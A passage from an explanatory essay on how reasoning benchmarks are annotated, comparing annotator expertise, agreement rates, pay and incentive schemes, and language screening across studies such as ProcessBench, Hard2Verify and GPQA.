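The 52.87% is also out of date. *LSR-Ben* tested recent models on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of problems from grade-school to olympiad mathematics. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a model that accepts every solution gets zero. With extended reasoning, Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 scored 80.1. GPT-4's word-sorting results from 2023 come to about 53 on the same scale.

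Scores are lower outside familiar mathematics. On LSR-Ben's own scientific and logical items, the two models scored 64.4 and 58.9. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on solutions to recent olympiad problems, most of which required a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5 scored 69.7 when it had to name the first wrong step, and 75.7 when it judged every step and the first one it marked wrong counted as its answer. Newer models may well do better.

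None of these scores has a human counterpart on the same items, but *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) compared human experts with models. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and on some tasks the experts outperformed even the best models tested. This comparison was more demanding than the one in BIG-Bench Mistake because the questions were difficult and the people were specialists.

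### Graduates, specialists and authors

Most later benchmarks follow a procedure from PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 labels on steps in solutions to competition problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how annotators sorted the steps into three groups. A neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and "contains only computations that can be verified easily". A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Every other step is negative. A correct step can therefore be negative if its computation is hard to check, which depends on who is checking. A number theorist and a first-year student could both follow the instructions and label the same step differently.

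The annotators saw the final answer, because it sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings, but they saw no worked solution. In the first phase, they could write a step themselves when all the model's suggestions were bad. Many solutions got stuck in reasonable remarks that made little progress, or in bad steps that needed constant supervision. In the second phase, the team generated complete solutions in advance and ended the task at the first negative step. Tyen and colleagues adopted the same stopping rule for their puzzles.

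In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems. Candidates read a manual, watched a demonstration video and labelled a small trial set, and the team recruited those who did well. Two annotators labelled each solution, and a supervisor reviewed any disagreement about whether the solution was correct or where it first went wrong. The team then rechecked half of the labelled questions, and the authors inspected about a tenth.

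For MR-Ben, which has 5,975 solutions, Zeng and colleagues used an annotation company that recruited people with at least a bachelor's degree. They chose annotators by their performance on a trial set for each subject. Two people labelled each solution, and a quality controller settled disagreements. Annotators who had not taken part in the first round then reviewed every problem. The paper's 92% agreement rate comes from 100 cases in which an author checked whether GPT-4-Turbo had correctly graded another model's explanation of an error, so it does not measure agreement between annotators.

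Benchmark authors often act as judges. The first author of MR-GSM8K was one of its four supervisors, and Pandit and colleagues labelled three solutions to olympiad problems before going through samples with their annotators and revising the instructions. Authors know best what they mean by an error, so their labels ought to fit the guidelines, but for the same reason their labels are a poor test of whether other people can apply the guidelines.

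The *LSR-Ben* team wanted annotators with a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject for its scientific items, and let them skip any item they did not feel competent to judge. Three annotators labelled each solution and gave reasons. If they disagreed, they read each other's labels and reasons, and could change their minds or write a rebuttal. In a second round they read the rebuttals and decided again. The team credits this procedure for its high rate of unanimity, so the reported rates apparently measure agreement after the exchange. They range from 72.0% for mixed logical problems to 92.1% for inductive ones. The reported overall rate of 76.4% is probably a mistake, since the nine subjects have nearly equal numbers of items and their rates average about 81%.

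Zheng and colleagues required the doctoral-level mathematicians who labelled ProcessBench to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Even these experts told the team that they hesitated when checking solutions to problems they did not know how to solve themselves. The team then gave them reference solutions, which sped up the work and probably improved the labels. But an annotator with a reference solution may treat any departure from it as an error. Pandit and colleagues also supplied official solutions, and warned annotators in the instructions that other approaches may be equally valid.

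Pandit and colleagues describe their annotators as PhD-level experts in the introduction, but the appendix reports that only 35 of the 52 had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each of the 200 solutions was annotated once and then reviewed three times, which produced 1,860 labelled steps and took over 500 hours. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, or 510 hours for all 200. This fits the stated total only if the 63 minutes cover all three reviews. Each review would then have taken about 21 minutes, less than a quarter of the time spent on the first annotation. That is enough to examine doubtful steps, but probably not enough to check an olympiad proof from scratch.

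This table compares the pools. A dash means that the paper's section on annotation quality describes the checks but gives no rate of agreement between annotators.

| Benchmark | Annotators | Screening or preparation | Labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | No expertise in the subject | Written guidelines | At least 3 | Alpha of 0.979 to 0.998 |
| MR-GSM8K | Trained annotators | Manual, video and trial set | 2, and a supervisor for disputes | – |
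| MR-Ben | Bachelor's degree or higher | Training and trial set | 2, and a quality controller for disputes | – |
| LSR-Ben | Bachelor's degree | Competence test and training | 3 | 72% to 92% unanimous, apparently after discussion |
| ProcessBench | Doctoral-level mathematicians | Examination and tutorial | 3 to 5 | First three unanimous on 48% to 67% of faulty solutions and 80% to 96% of sound ones |
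| Hard2Verify | Two-thirds with a graduate degree | Pilot rounds | 1, then three reviews | – |

Recchia and colleagues used experts in each field. For some datasets, they prompted models to insert flaws into solutions, which experts then reviewed and sometimes rewrote. In those cases, the experts had to confirm that an intended error was present rather than search for an unknown one.

### Different guidelines, different errors

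The pools also used different definitions of an error. Annotators for MR-GSM8K and MR-Ben looked for the first step that makes the correct result unreachable. The earlier proof that 97 is prime never tests division by 7, but its conclusion is correct, so step 3 does not meet that definition. An annotator might still reject the proof, because annotators also had to check that a correct answer followed from the reasoning. The Hard2Verify guidelines leave less room for doubt because they require every conclusion to follow from earlier correct steps. Step 3 is therefore wrong, and so would be any later step that relied on it.

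These definitions can produce disagreements unrelated to ability. *LeanPRM* (2026) presents an automatic verifier whose training labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. In ProcessBench, a missing justification counts only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference explains most of the gap between its verifier's verdicts and ProcessBench's labels. Across three versions of the verifier, each trained more than the last, the number of flags placed before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The increase could mean that the verifier was learning a stricter standard or that it was flagging steps too readily. The team has not yet audited the early flags to find out which.

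The same problem arises when a lay annotator accepts a step and a mathematician rejects it. Researchers who compare the two pools therefore have to give both the same guidelines, preferably with examples of gaps that do and do not count.

### The same items before different judges

The clearest evidence about expertise comes from studies in which two pools of annotators judge the same material. Some of the best known cover writing and translation rather than reasoning. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) had crowdworkers and English teachers rate stories written by people and by a language model. The teachers rated the human stories higher. The crowdworkers, who had passed strict qualification filters, did not distinguish the two when they rated stories one at a time, but they did better when they saw a human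 story and a machine story side by side.

That last result complicates the usual conclusion that crowdworkers lack the necessary skill. Some of them could evidently see the difference but had no stable idea of what a good story should score. Teachers, who grade writing for a living, already have such a standard. This suggests that experts are useful for finding errors partly because they have a settled view of what makes a solution acceptable, and that a team could give non-experts some of that view through worked examples.

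*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice of judges can change a benchmark's results. Professional translators marked errors in the output of leading translation systems from a 2020 competition. The resulting ranking of systems differed substantially from the one based on crowdworkers' scores, and the professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the professionals marked individual errors with the whole document in view, while the crowdworkers gave overall scores. But if the professionals were closer to the truth, a developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which systems were best.

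Cecil and Freedman's comparison of medical professionals with fact-checkers is closer to checking expert answers. In 9% of cases, the fact-checkers found errors that the specialists missed, more than we would expect if the specialists were simply better at the same task. Fact-checkers are not lay annotators, and some of the extra errors they reported may have been false alarms. But the result fits the idea that specialists read for substance and may accept a loose statement because they know what the writer meant, while a careful outsider checks it against a source.

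Each benchmark of reasoning traces took its labels from a single pool of annotators, so the benchmarks do not allow a direct comparison between pools. They do contain errors that a lay annotator could hardly have found. In one solution in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that equality at one point does not make two polynomials identical. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without mentioning the problem. In another solution, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out. Nothing written in that proof is false, so a reader has to know enough to notice the missing case. GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, depends on a similar gap in knowledge, because its builders wanted questions that experts could answer and skilled outsiders could not.

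Expertise probably matters less for finding a slip in arithmetic or a missing word in a sorted list. Patience and a clear interface may matter more than a degree for these tasks, and a mathematician with a doctorate who finds them tedious might do worse than a lay annotator. BIG-Bench Mistake is good evidence that lay annotators can find such errors.

### Why agreement does not rank the pools

The reported agreement figures are lower for annotators with more education. Lay annotators had alphas near 1, people with bachelor's degrees were unanimous on about 81% of items, and doctoral-level mathematicians were unanimous on fewer than half of the hardest faulty solutions. The most obvious reason to doubt that education makes annotators less reliable is that the pools read different items. ProcessBench shows how much the items matter, because Zheng and colleagues used the same kind of annotator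 and the same guidelines for four sets of problems. The figures below are the shares of solutions on which the first three annotators were unanimous.

| Source of the problems | Faulty solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (mostly competition problems) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

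Agreement falls by 16 to 19 points between the easiest and the hardest set. The true fall may be larger, because the figures exclude solutions that the team discarded for lack of agreement, and the team probably discarded more of them for harder problems. Part of the fall may be due to length rather than difficulty. Faulty solutions average 5.3 steps in the easiest set and 8.6 in the hardest, so annotators have more steps to choose from when they mark the first error.

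Difficulty cannot fully explain the disagreement, though. Grade-school problems are not hard for people with doctoral-level mathematics, yet the first three annotators disagreed on a third of the faulty solutions. They were unanimous on nearly all of the sound solutions, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about faults. One plausible reason is that a misunderstanding can begin in one step and only produce a false number in the next, so annotators who agree about what went wrong can still mark different steps. This is less likely with the puzzles in BIG-Bench Mistake, because each step is short and follows a fixed format.

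Agreement can also be high because annotators miss the same errors. For example, Pandit and colleagues tested several models on the same 1,860 steps, of which 780 were wrong according to the human labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each passed 98% of the correct steps, but GPT-4.1 caught only 14% of the wrong ones and Llama-3.3-70B only 10%. These rates imply that the two models gave the same verdict on at least 88% of the steps, and that both passed at least 591 of the 780 wrong ones. GPT-5 caught 79% of the wrong steps, and its verdicts matched the human labels on about 88% of all steps. The two models that missed most of the errors therefore agreed with each other at least as often as GPT-5 agreed with the experts.

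Correcting for chance does not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5's verdicts and the human labels have a kappa of about 0.74. The kappa between the two weaker models can't be calculated from their rates alone, because it depends on whether they flagged the same steps. It could be around zero, or as high as 0.84 if both caught the same few obvious errors.

Lay annotators who cannot follow an olympiad proof may pass every step that sounds confident, so three of them could agree on a label that a specialist would reject. Their agreement might fall as the problems get harder, then rise again once the problems are so hard that nobody objects to anything. Specialists who notice subtle gaps have more to disagree about. Lower agreement among them could be a good sign, but it could also mean that the guidelines are vague, and the agreement figure alone is not enough to tell which.

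The most direct way to rank pools of annotators would be to give them the same traces under the same guidelines, then count how many known errors each pool finds and how many sound steps it rejects. It is hard to establish which steps are errors, and if specialists supply the reference labels, the test favours people who think like specialists. Planting errors avoids this bias, and some of the flawed solutions that Recchia and colleagues collected began that way. But Pandit and colleagues object that inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. A planted slip may also be easier to find than a gap that runs through a whole argument, which would make lay annotators look more capable than they are. A fair test would therefore need both planted and natural errors, with specialists settling the natural ones and writing down their reasons so that lay annotators who disagree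 can dispute them.

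## How annotators are paid and what pay does to their work

Specialists cost far more than lay annotators, so having both groups judge the same reasoning traces would be expensive. Published rates range from about $1 to several hundred dollars an hour. The method of payment also matters, because it can make some labels more profitable than others.

### What each form of payment rewards

An annotator on an hourly rate earns the same per hour whether she skims a ten-step solution or spends half an hour on one inference. She has no reason to rush, but some employers set an expected time for each task because she also has no reason to finish. When that limit is tight, hourly pay resembles payment per item. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. More than half of those with time limits felt the limits were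 often too short for accurate work.

Payment per item rewards speed. At $6 per solution, an annotator who takes twelve minutes earns $30 an hour, and one who takes six minutes earns $60. Annotators therefore also have a reason to let a chatbot do the reading. When a benchmark asks for the first wrong step, payment per item can favour early errors, because the annotator stops reading at the step she marks. She earns as much for marking step 2 of a ten-step solution as for checking all ten steps. If the team also asks for a written reason whenever she marks an error, accepting the whole solution may take less work, and the payment then favours finding no errors.

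An accuracy bonus pays annotators extra when a label matches a gold label the team already has. As long as annotators can't tell which items have gold labels, the bonus rewards care on every item, but it also rewards thinking like the people who wrote the gold labels. A bonus for matching other annotators is cheap because it needs no gold labels, but it rewards annotators for guessing correctly what others will say.

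Some annotators receive no fee for the items they label. Salaried staff earn nothing extra for labeling quickly, though they may care what their manager thinks of their labels. Course credit mostly rewards students for turning up and finishing. Authorship can attract experts who wouldn't work for an hourly fee. It also gives question writers a reason to submit many questions and to defend them when somebody disputes the answers. Prizes have a similar effect, and Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, had a prize pool for its writers.

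### Rates in recent papers

*H2HMem* (Zhu, Yang et al., 2026) paid six undergraduates $1 an hour to check images and question–answer pairs for a benchmark of how well AI agents remember and reason about conversations between people. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi et al., 2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $7.50 an hour to decide whether a passage supported an answer to a search query. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi et al., 2026) paid contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject $35 an hour to grade search results.

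Two other papers give no pay rate. Full-time interns or employees annotated Han and colleagues' ride-booking benchmark as part of their jobs. White and Arase (2026) hired three native English speakers through an annotation company for *FreqBLiMP*, a benchmark of grammar with rare words. They describe the company's fee as high enough for adequate pay but don't give the fee or the annotators' share of it.

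| Paper | Annotators | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Undergraduates | $1 an hour | Fleiss' kappa of 0.83 for images and 0.79 for question–answer pairs |
| Ban and colleagues | Mechanical Turk workers | $7.50 an hour | Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Graduates | $35 an hour | Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57 |
| Han and colleagues | Interns and employees | Part of the job, amount not given | Cohen's kappa of 0.66 on the hardest comparisons |
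| White and Arase | Native speakers hired through a company | Not given | At least two of three chose the intended sentence in 82% of pairs |

Across the three papers that give an hourly rate, agreement is lower where pay is higher. This doesn't show that higher pay reduces agreement, because the papers used different tasks and agreement coefficients. For example, Schmidt and colleagues' annotators graded documents on a scale from 0 to 4, while Ban and colleagues' workers chose between two options.

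The hourly rates are also less informative than they look. Zhu and colleagues' students worked for about 120 hours altogether and earned about $20 each on average. They spent 40 of those hours on 2,236 question–answer pairs. Two students refined each pair independently, so each had about 32 seconds per pair, or less if they also read pairs that the team later threw out. In that time, a student had to check that the question was clear and that the conversation, which could run to sixteen sessions, supported only one answer. This is very fast, even though the students had already seen the conversations when they checked the images.

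Ban and colleagues had three workers judge each of 4,056 passages on which two language models disagreed, and reported a total human cost of about $506, or about 4 cents per judgement. At that price, a worker earns the stated $7.50 an hour only if each judgement takes about 20 seconds, including the time to read the query, the accepted answers, the passage and the models' arguments. The paper gives a time of 30 seconds per item for crowdworkers who don't see the arguments. At that speed, workers would earn about $5 an hour, so the stated rate was probably too optimistic unless the $506 leaves out some of the payments.

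The team also rejected a worker's answers if the worker failed any attention check, which is an item with a known answer that tests whether people are reading. On Mechanical Turk, a team can withhold payment for answers it rejects. The right response to every check was "relevant", so a worker could pass them all by giving that response to everything, and the safest way to get paid was to choose "relevant" when in doubt.

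### Advertised rates and actual earnings

Advertised rates for specialists can be far higher. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects pay from the job boards of companies that recruit annotators for AI developers. On 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. The median was $114 at AfterQuery but $37 at Invisible. In law, medicine and finance, company medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives advertised rates of $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

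An advertised hourly rate doesn't determine what an annotator earns, because the advertisement doesn't guarantee any hours. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or less than an hour and a half at $90 an hour. The average covers many kinds of work at different rates, so it doesn't show how long anyone worked. But with an average of $133, no more than about one contractor in five could be earning $720 a day, the pay for eight hours at $90 an hour.

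Workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. 30% received pay for the time when no tasks were available. For a worker with the median wage and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the effective wage to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.80.

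The survey report also lists unpaid training among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet. Short projects make this worse. If a contractor spends four unpaid hours on a manual and a test before twenty hours of work at $35 an hour, her pay averages about $29 an hour.

People with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey, and 160 workers is a small sample of a varied industry. Most of the figures shouldn't be applied to mathematicians who label proofs. But 87% of respondents reported regularly receiving tasks they had not been adequately trained for, which bears directly on labels. If these workers disagree with each other, paying them more would not by itself help them understand the guidelines.

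### What GPQA paid for

In a post on an NYU website, one of the creators of GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, puts its cost at about $120,000, without the author's own salary, and the average pay of experts at almost $100 an hour. The post gives a rough breakdown for each question:

| Work | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 30 | 30 |
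| Answering it as an expert in the field | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Answering it as an expert in another field | 3 | 20 | 60 |

This adds up to two hours, or about $200, per question. At that price, $120,000 pays for about 600 questions.

Half of the time in this breakdown goes to the non-expert validators, people from other fields who test whether an outsider can find the answer. Their failure is evidence that a question is difficult only if they try hard to answer it. On a flat fee, a validator could guess and move on, and almost every question would look hard. GPQA's team therefore offered them large bonuses for correct answers. The validators spent over 35 minutes per question on average, which the post attributes to the bonuses and to their own interest in the questions.

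Writers need a different incentive, because a good question is one to which experts give the stored answer and outsiders don't. For example, a benchmark with the same aim as GPQA could pay a writer $40 per question, plus $25 for each of two experts who gives the stored answer and $20 for each of three outsiders who doesn't. These amounts are invented, not GPQA's.

| Question | Experts who give the stored answer | Outsiders who give it | Writer's pay |
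|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and hard | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 | $150 |
| Sound but easy | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | $90 |
| Wrong stored answer | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 | $100 |

The writer earns more for a question with a wrong stored answer than for an easy question, because nobody's answer matches the wrong one. The team could fix this by paying for the outsiders' failures only if both experts give the stored answer. The writer would then earn $40 for the faulty question. But the writer would earn $65 for a sound, hard question that one expert gets wrong, which is less than for the easy one, so writers would have a reason to avoid the most difficult problems. Under either rule, a writer can earn as much for a question that depends on an obscure fact as for one that takes long reasoning. This is a problem for a benchmark of reasoning, and a bonus based on who answers correctly cannot solve it.

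Longer checks would catch more mistakes, but the cost rises quickly. If GPQA's five validators had each taken 90 minutes, as Pandit and colleagues' graders did, each question would have taken eight hours, and 600 questions would have cost about $480,000.

### What experiments on pay have found

Pay can affect who accepts the work, how much of it they do and how accurately they do it. If a team doubles its rate and gets better labels, the same annotators may be trying harder, or more skilled annotators may have signed up. To separate these effects, researchers can recruit everyone at one advertised rate and then raise the pay of a randomly chosen half.

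The evidence on who signs up is mostly anecdotal. GPQA's creator found that most people with deep expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so the team had to rely partly on experts' interest in testing AI. This suggests higher fees bring in more specialists only up to a point. The rates advertised in late 2026 are high enough that this may have changed in some fields.

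The best-known result on the amount of pay comes from two experiments that Mason and Watts ran on Mechanical Turk in 2009. Workers who were paid more did more work, but not better work. Mason and Watts attribute this to anchoring: people who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than people who were paid less. The method of payment did affect quality. Workers paid for each quota of work they completed did better work for less money than workers paid an equivalent rate per item.

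More work per person is useful if a team has a long queue of simple items, but less so when each annotator labels a fixed batch, as in many reasoning benchmarks. The result also concerns people who had already chosen to work on Mechanical Turk, where tasks are small and pay little. A mathematician whose fee was cut from $90 to $10 would probably leave, so the result doesn't imply that such a cut would reduce only the quantity of work.

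In later randomised experiments on Mechanical Turk, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues offered workers a bonus for high-quality work (*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*). The bonus improved quality on some tasks. Where it did, the exact standard workers had to meet made little difference, which helps teams that must choose one without much evidence. The improvement is compatible with Mason and Watts' result, because a higher rate that everyone receives regardless of quality gives workers no reason to double-check their answers.

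In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared many more incentives on a content analysis task, in which workers answered questions about material they were given. Horton and Shaw's slides in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* list fourteen treatments. Some were social, such as a personal appeal with a photo or a reminder to do the right thing. Others were financial, including rewards for accuracy or agreement with other workers, and penalties for inaccuracy or disagreement.

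Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes an average of 2.08 correct answers for workers in the control group. A penalty for disagreement and a scoring rule called the Bayesian truth serum each raised that average by almost half an answer, or a little under 25%. The social incentives tested had no measurable effect.

Because the study compared fourteen treatments, the two that performed best probably benefited from some luck, and their true effects may be smaller than measured. Shaw and colleagues also found that workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States regardless of treatment. The choice of workers can matter at least as much as the choice of bonus.

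### Why a bonus for agreement can backfire

A penalty for disagreement made workers more accurate even though it wasn't based on accuracy, probably because careless work was the main problem. If most workers can find the right answer when they look, that answer is also the best guess about what others will say, so a worker who wants to match them has to look.

Paying annotators a bonus for matching the majority can discourage them from reporting errors that are hard to see. Suppose three annotators judge a step, and each earns a bonus if her label matches the majority. Ana is certain that the step is wrong, but the flaw is subtle, and she expects each of the other two to notice it only 40% of the time. If she marks the step as wrong, the chance that at least one of them agrees is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. If she marks it as correct, that chance is 1 − 0.4² = 84%, so she is more likely to earn the bonus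 by hiding the error.

The effect on a dataset can be large. Suppose 10 of 100 steps contain flaws like this one, each annotator independently notices 40% of them, and nobody objects to a sound step. If the annotators are honest, any two agree on about 95% of steps, and the majority label catches three or four of the ten flaws. If they all follow the bonus, they catch none of the flaws but agree on every step, so a reader who saw only the raw agreement would think the bonus had worked. Cohen's kappa would be undefined, because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides by zero.

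Prelec (2004) proposed a scoring rule to solve this problem in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people collectively predicted. For example, if respondents predict that 15% will mark a step as wrong and 30% do, "wrong" scores well. "Correct" scores badly, even though it is the majority answer, because only 70% chose it when 85% were predicted to. Prelec showed that, under the rule's assumptions, honest answers earn the highest expected score even for people who believe they are in the minority.

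The rule rewards honesty, but an honest annotator can still miss the error. It also works poorly with three annotators per item, because the share who choose an answer can only be zero, a third, two-thirds or one. It is unclear how much the rule itself improved accuracy in Shaw and colleagues' experiment. Workers were more accurate in treatments that combined money with thinking about other people's responses, but that thinking may have made them read more carefully.

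A team can reward agreement without offering a bonus for it. In Schmidt and colleagues' study, a separate team managed the annotators and could exclude anyone who agreed too little with the others. If annotators know about such a rule, each unusual label puts their future pay at risk. The study shows little sign that the rule did harm. The team excluded only one person, and restoring that person's labels changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. An alpha of 0.57 also suggests that annotators felt free to disagree. The risk is probably greater on Mechanical Turk, where Ban and colleagues admitted only workers whose earlier employers had approved more than 90% of their tasks. A worker close to that limit has good reason to avoid a correct label that might look wrong.

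### A trial on reasoning tasks

Neither these three experiments nor the benchmarks above compared different levels or forms of pay for the same task of judging reasoning. The experiments support bonuses for quality on simple tasks, but it is uncertain whether a bonus would help a mathematician find a gap in a proof. She may already be trying as hard as she can, in which case more time or a clearer guideline would help more than money.

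Researchers could settle this by adapting the planted-error test for comparing pools of annotators. They would recruit all the annotators from one pool and randomly assign each to an hourly rate, a rate per item or a bonus for accuracy. Counting the sound steps that annotators reject would matter even more than when comparing pools, since a bonus for finding errors could lead annotators to object to everything.

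The main obstacle is cost. A trial needs about 350 judgements per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of planted errors that annotators find, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each annotator judges several traces. If each olympiad solution takes 90 minutes to judge and annotators earn $90 an hour, each group costs about $47,000. The same trial with word-sorting puzzles would be far cheaper, but the result might not apply to proofs.

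### Fair pay

Whether pay is fair does not depend on whether it improves labels. If Mason and Watts' result applied to some task, a team could cut its rate and receive less work with no loss of quality, but that would not make the lower rate fair.

Ban and colleagues justify paying $7.50 an hour by noting that it exceeds the US federal minimum wage. This is a weak standard even within the United States, because many states set a higher minimum. Mechanical Turk workers also live in different countries, so the same rate may be good pay for one worker and poor pay for another.

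Zhu and colleagues describe their rate of $1 an hour as in line with local student wages. A local standard is reasonable in principle, since prices differ between countries, but readers cannot check the comparison because the paper gives no figure for those wages. It says only that the students came from the authors' institution, and the authors work at universities in China and California. Even a rate that matched local wages would be unfair if fairness means the same pay for the same work wherever the annotator lives.

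Besides the amount of pay, annotators' freedom to refuse is a concern. Students may find it hard to turn down a request from their own university, and interns a task that their employer counts as part of the job. Zhu and colleagues obtained informed consent, and Han and colleagues told annotators how they would use the labels. These steps help but don't remove the imbalance of power.

Disclosure would make these judgements easier. An hourly rate is hard to interpret without the price per item and the median time annotators took, as the 4-cent judgements show. A paper should also state whether the team paid for training, qualification tests, waiting and rejected work. If a company hired the annotators, the researchers can ask for the hourly wage and report it, since the company's fee may be much higher than what the annotators earned.

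## Native speakers, language learners and the labels they give

Many teams also select annotators by language. White and Arase hired native English speakers for their grammar benchmark, which is reasonable because grammar depends on what sounds right to native speakers. The need for native speakers is less clear when annotators judge whether a proof in English is valid. Requiring them excludes many capable people, including many mathematicians, and there is little evidence on whether it improves the labels.

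### How teams screen for language

The cheapest way to screen annotators is to ask for their first language. On Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, a team can restrict a study to people who listed a particular first language in their profile. The answer records the language someone says they learned as a child, which is a poor guide to how well they read now. A person who spoke Hindi at home and went to school in English may well read English better than Hindi.

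Country filters select annotators by residence, which is a rough guide to dialect and everyday cultural knowledge, both of which can change labels. James cites large differences between countries in how people label hate speech written in English. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to false statements, required its English-speaking participants to live in the United States but let German and Chinese speakers live anywhere. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) accepted native English speakers from any country but limited Japanese annotators to residents of Japan and Chinese annotators to residents of China.

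Exams measure proficiency only in the skills they test. Yoo, Putri and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Annotation*, sorted learners of English by their scores on TOEFL, a test of academic English. For Indonesian, they accepted results from an oral interview, although the annotators' work was reading. Other teams rely on self-ratings. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, asked annotators to rate their reading and writing from 1 to 6 and to give the age at which they learned English. They cite research showing that such ratings usually approximate real skill reasonably well.

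Researchers may have only an annotation company's word that its annotators are native speakers. Profiles can also be false. *Pushback in a Haystack* asked Chinese-speaking participants to copy out a line of a Tang dynasty poem by hand, because many bots had posed as Chinese speakers in earlier research. One submission looked AI-generated, and the researchers removed that worker. This is a sensible check for bots, but someone who passes it may still struggle with a technical argument.

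Groups that differ in first language often differ in education too. The same study had 100 participants per language, and the Chinese speakers were the most educated on average, followed by the German and then the English speakers. When a model's response explicitly refuted a false statement, English and German speakers reliably lowered their belief in it, but Chinese speakers did not. The groups also judged different sets of statements, so this difference could reflect education or the choice of statements as easily as culture.

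Some papers treat being a native speaker as proof of competence. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) used one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to check an automatic judge, and states that this assignment "ensures that annotators can accurately assess the responses". With only one annotator per language, that claim cannot be tested by comparing two annotators' ratings. Each annotator's kappa with the judge was between 0.63 and 0.66, which does not show who was right when they disagreed.

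Readers can seldom check how well annotators knew the language they were labelling. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers described recruitment for 90.4% of the tasks but gave the annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0%. The reporting rate across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation prominently.

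### How language can change a verdict on reasoning

Suppose Ana and Ben, who both read English very well, are checking this invented solution:

1. Twelve pupils took the exam.
2. The school reported that all the pupils did not pass.
3. Therefore no pupil passed.

Ana takes step 2 to mean that each pupil failed, so she accepts step 3. Ben takes it to mean that not all of them passed, as in "all that glitters is not gold". On his reading up to eleven pupils may have passed, so he marks step 3 as wrong. They disagree about scope, meaning whether "not" applies to the verb alone or to the whole claim about all the pupils. An annotator's first language might influence which reading they choose. Mandarin, for example, separates the two meanings by word order. English allows both readings, though, so rewording step 2 would settle the label but hiring only native speakers would not.

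Quantifiers also have implied meanings. In conversation, "some of the roots are positive" suggests that others are not, but in mathematics all of them may be. An annotator who reads a proof with the conversational meaning in mind will wrongly accept the inference that some roots are not positive. Mathematical training probably prevents this mistake better than growing up with English does.

One of Yoo and colleagues' items raised a similar problem. Annotators had to decide how the sentence "People standing at street corner in France" relates to "Some people are taking a tour of the factory". The sentences conflict if they are about the same people; otherwise, the second could be true or false. The reference label was "contradiction", but the learners and the native speakers chose "neutral".

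Native speakers have a clearer advantage with idiom. One Indonesian question asked about a community's religion using a phrase that literally means "teachings believed by". Every native speaker found the answer, "Javanese religion", but no learner did. A Korean film review said that the story is difficult and that the film is worth watching, with no full stop between the two comments. Learners labelled the review negative, while native speakers saw that it was positive.

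Slow reading makes a long solution harder to keep in mind, but a reader who has to work through every sentence may also notice a gap that a fast reader misses.

Fluent wording could mislead both native speakers and learners. Models write smoothly even when they reason badly, and an annotator who judges by tone will accept steps she should reject. A learner may put so much effort into the language that she has little left for the logic, while a native speaker may skim because the text is easy to read. It is unclear which problem is bigger, and none of the experiments on annotators' language discussed here measured this.

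### What language learners got right

Yoo and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of learners with native speakers. They recruited 36 learners of English, Korean or Indonesian, at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, along with three native speakers of each language. The annotators worked on four tasks:

- sentiment analysis, deciding whether a text is positive or negative
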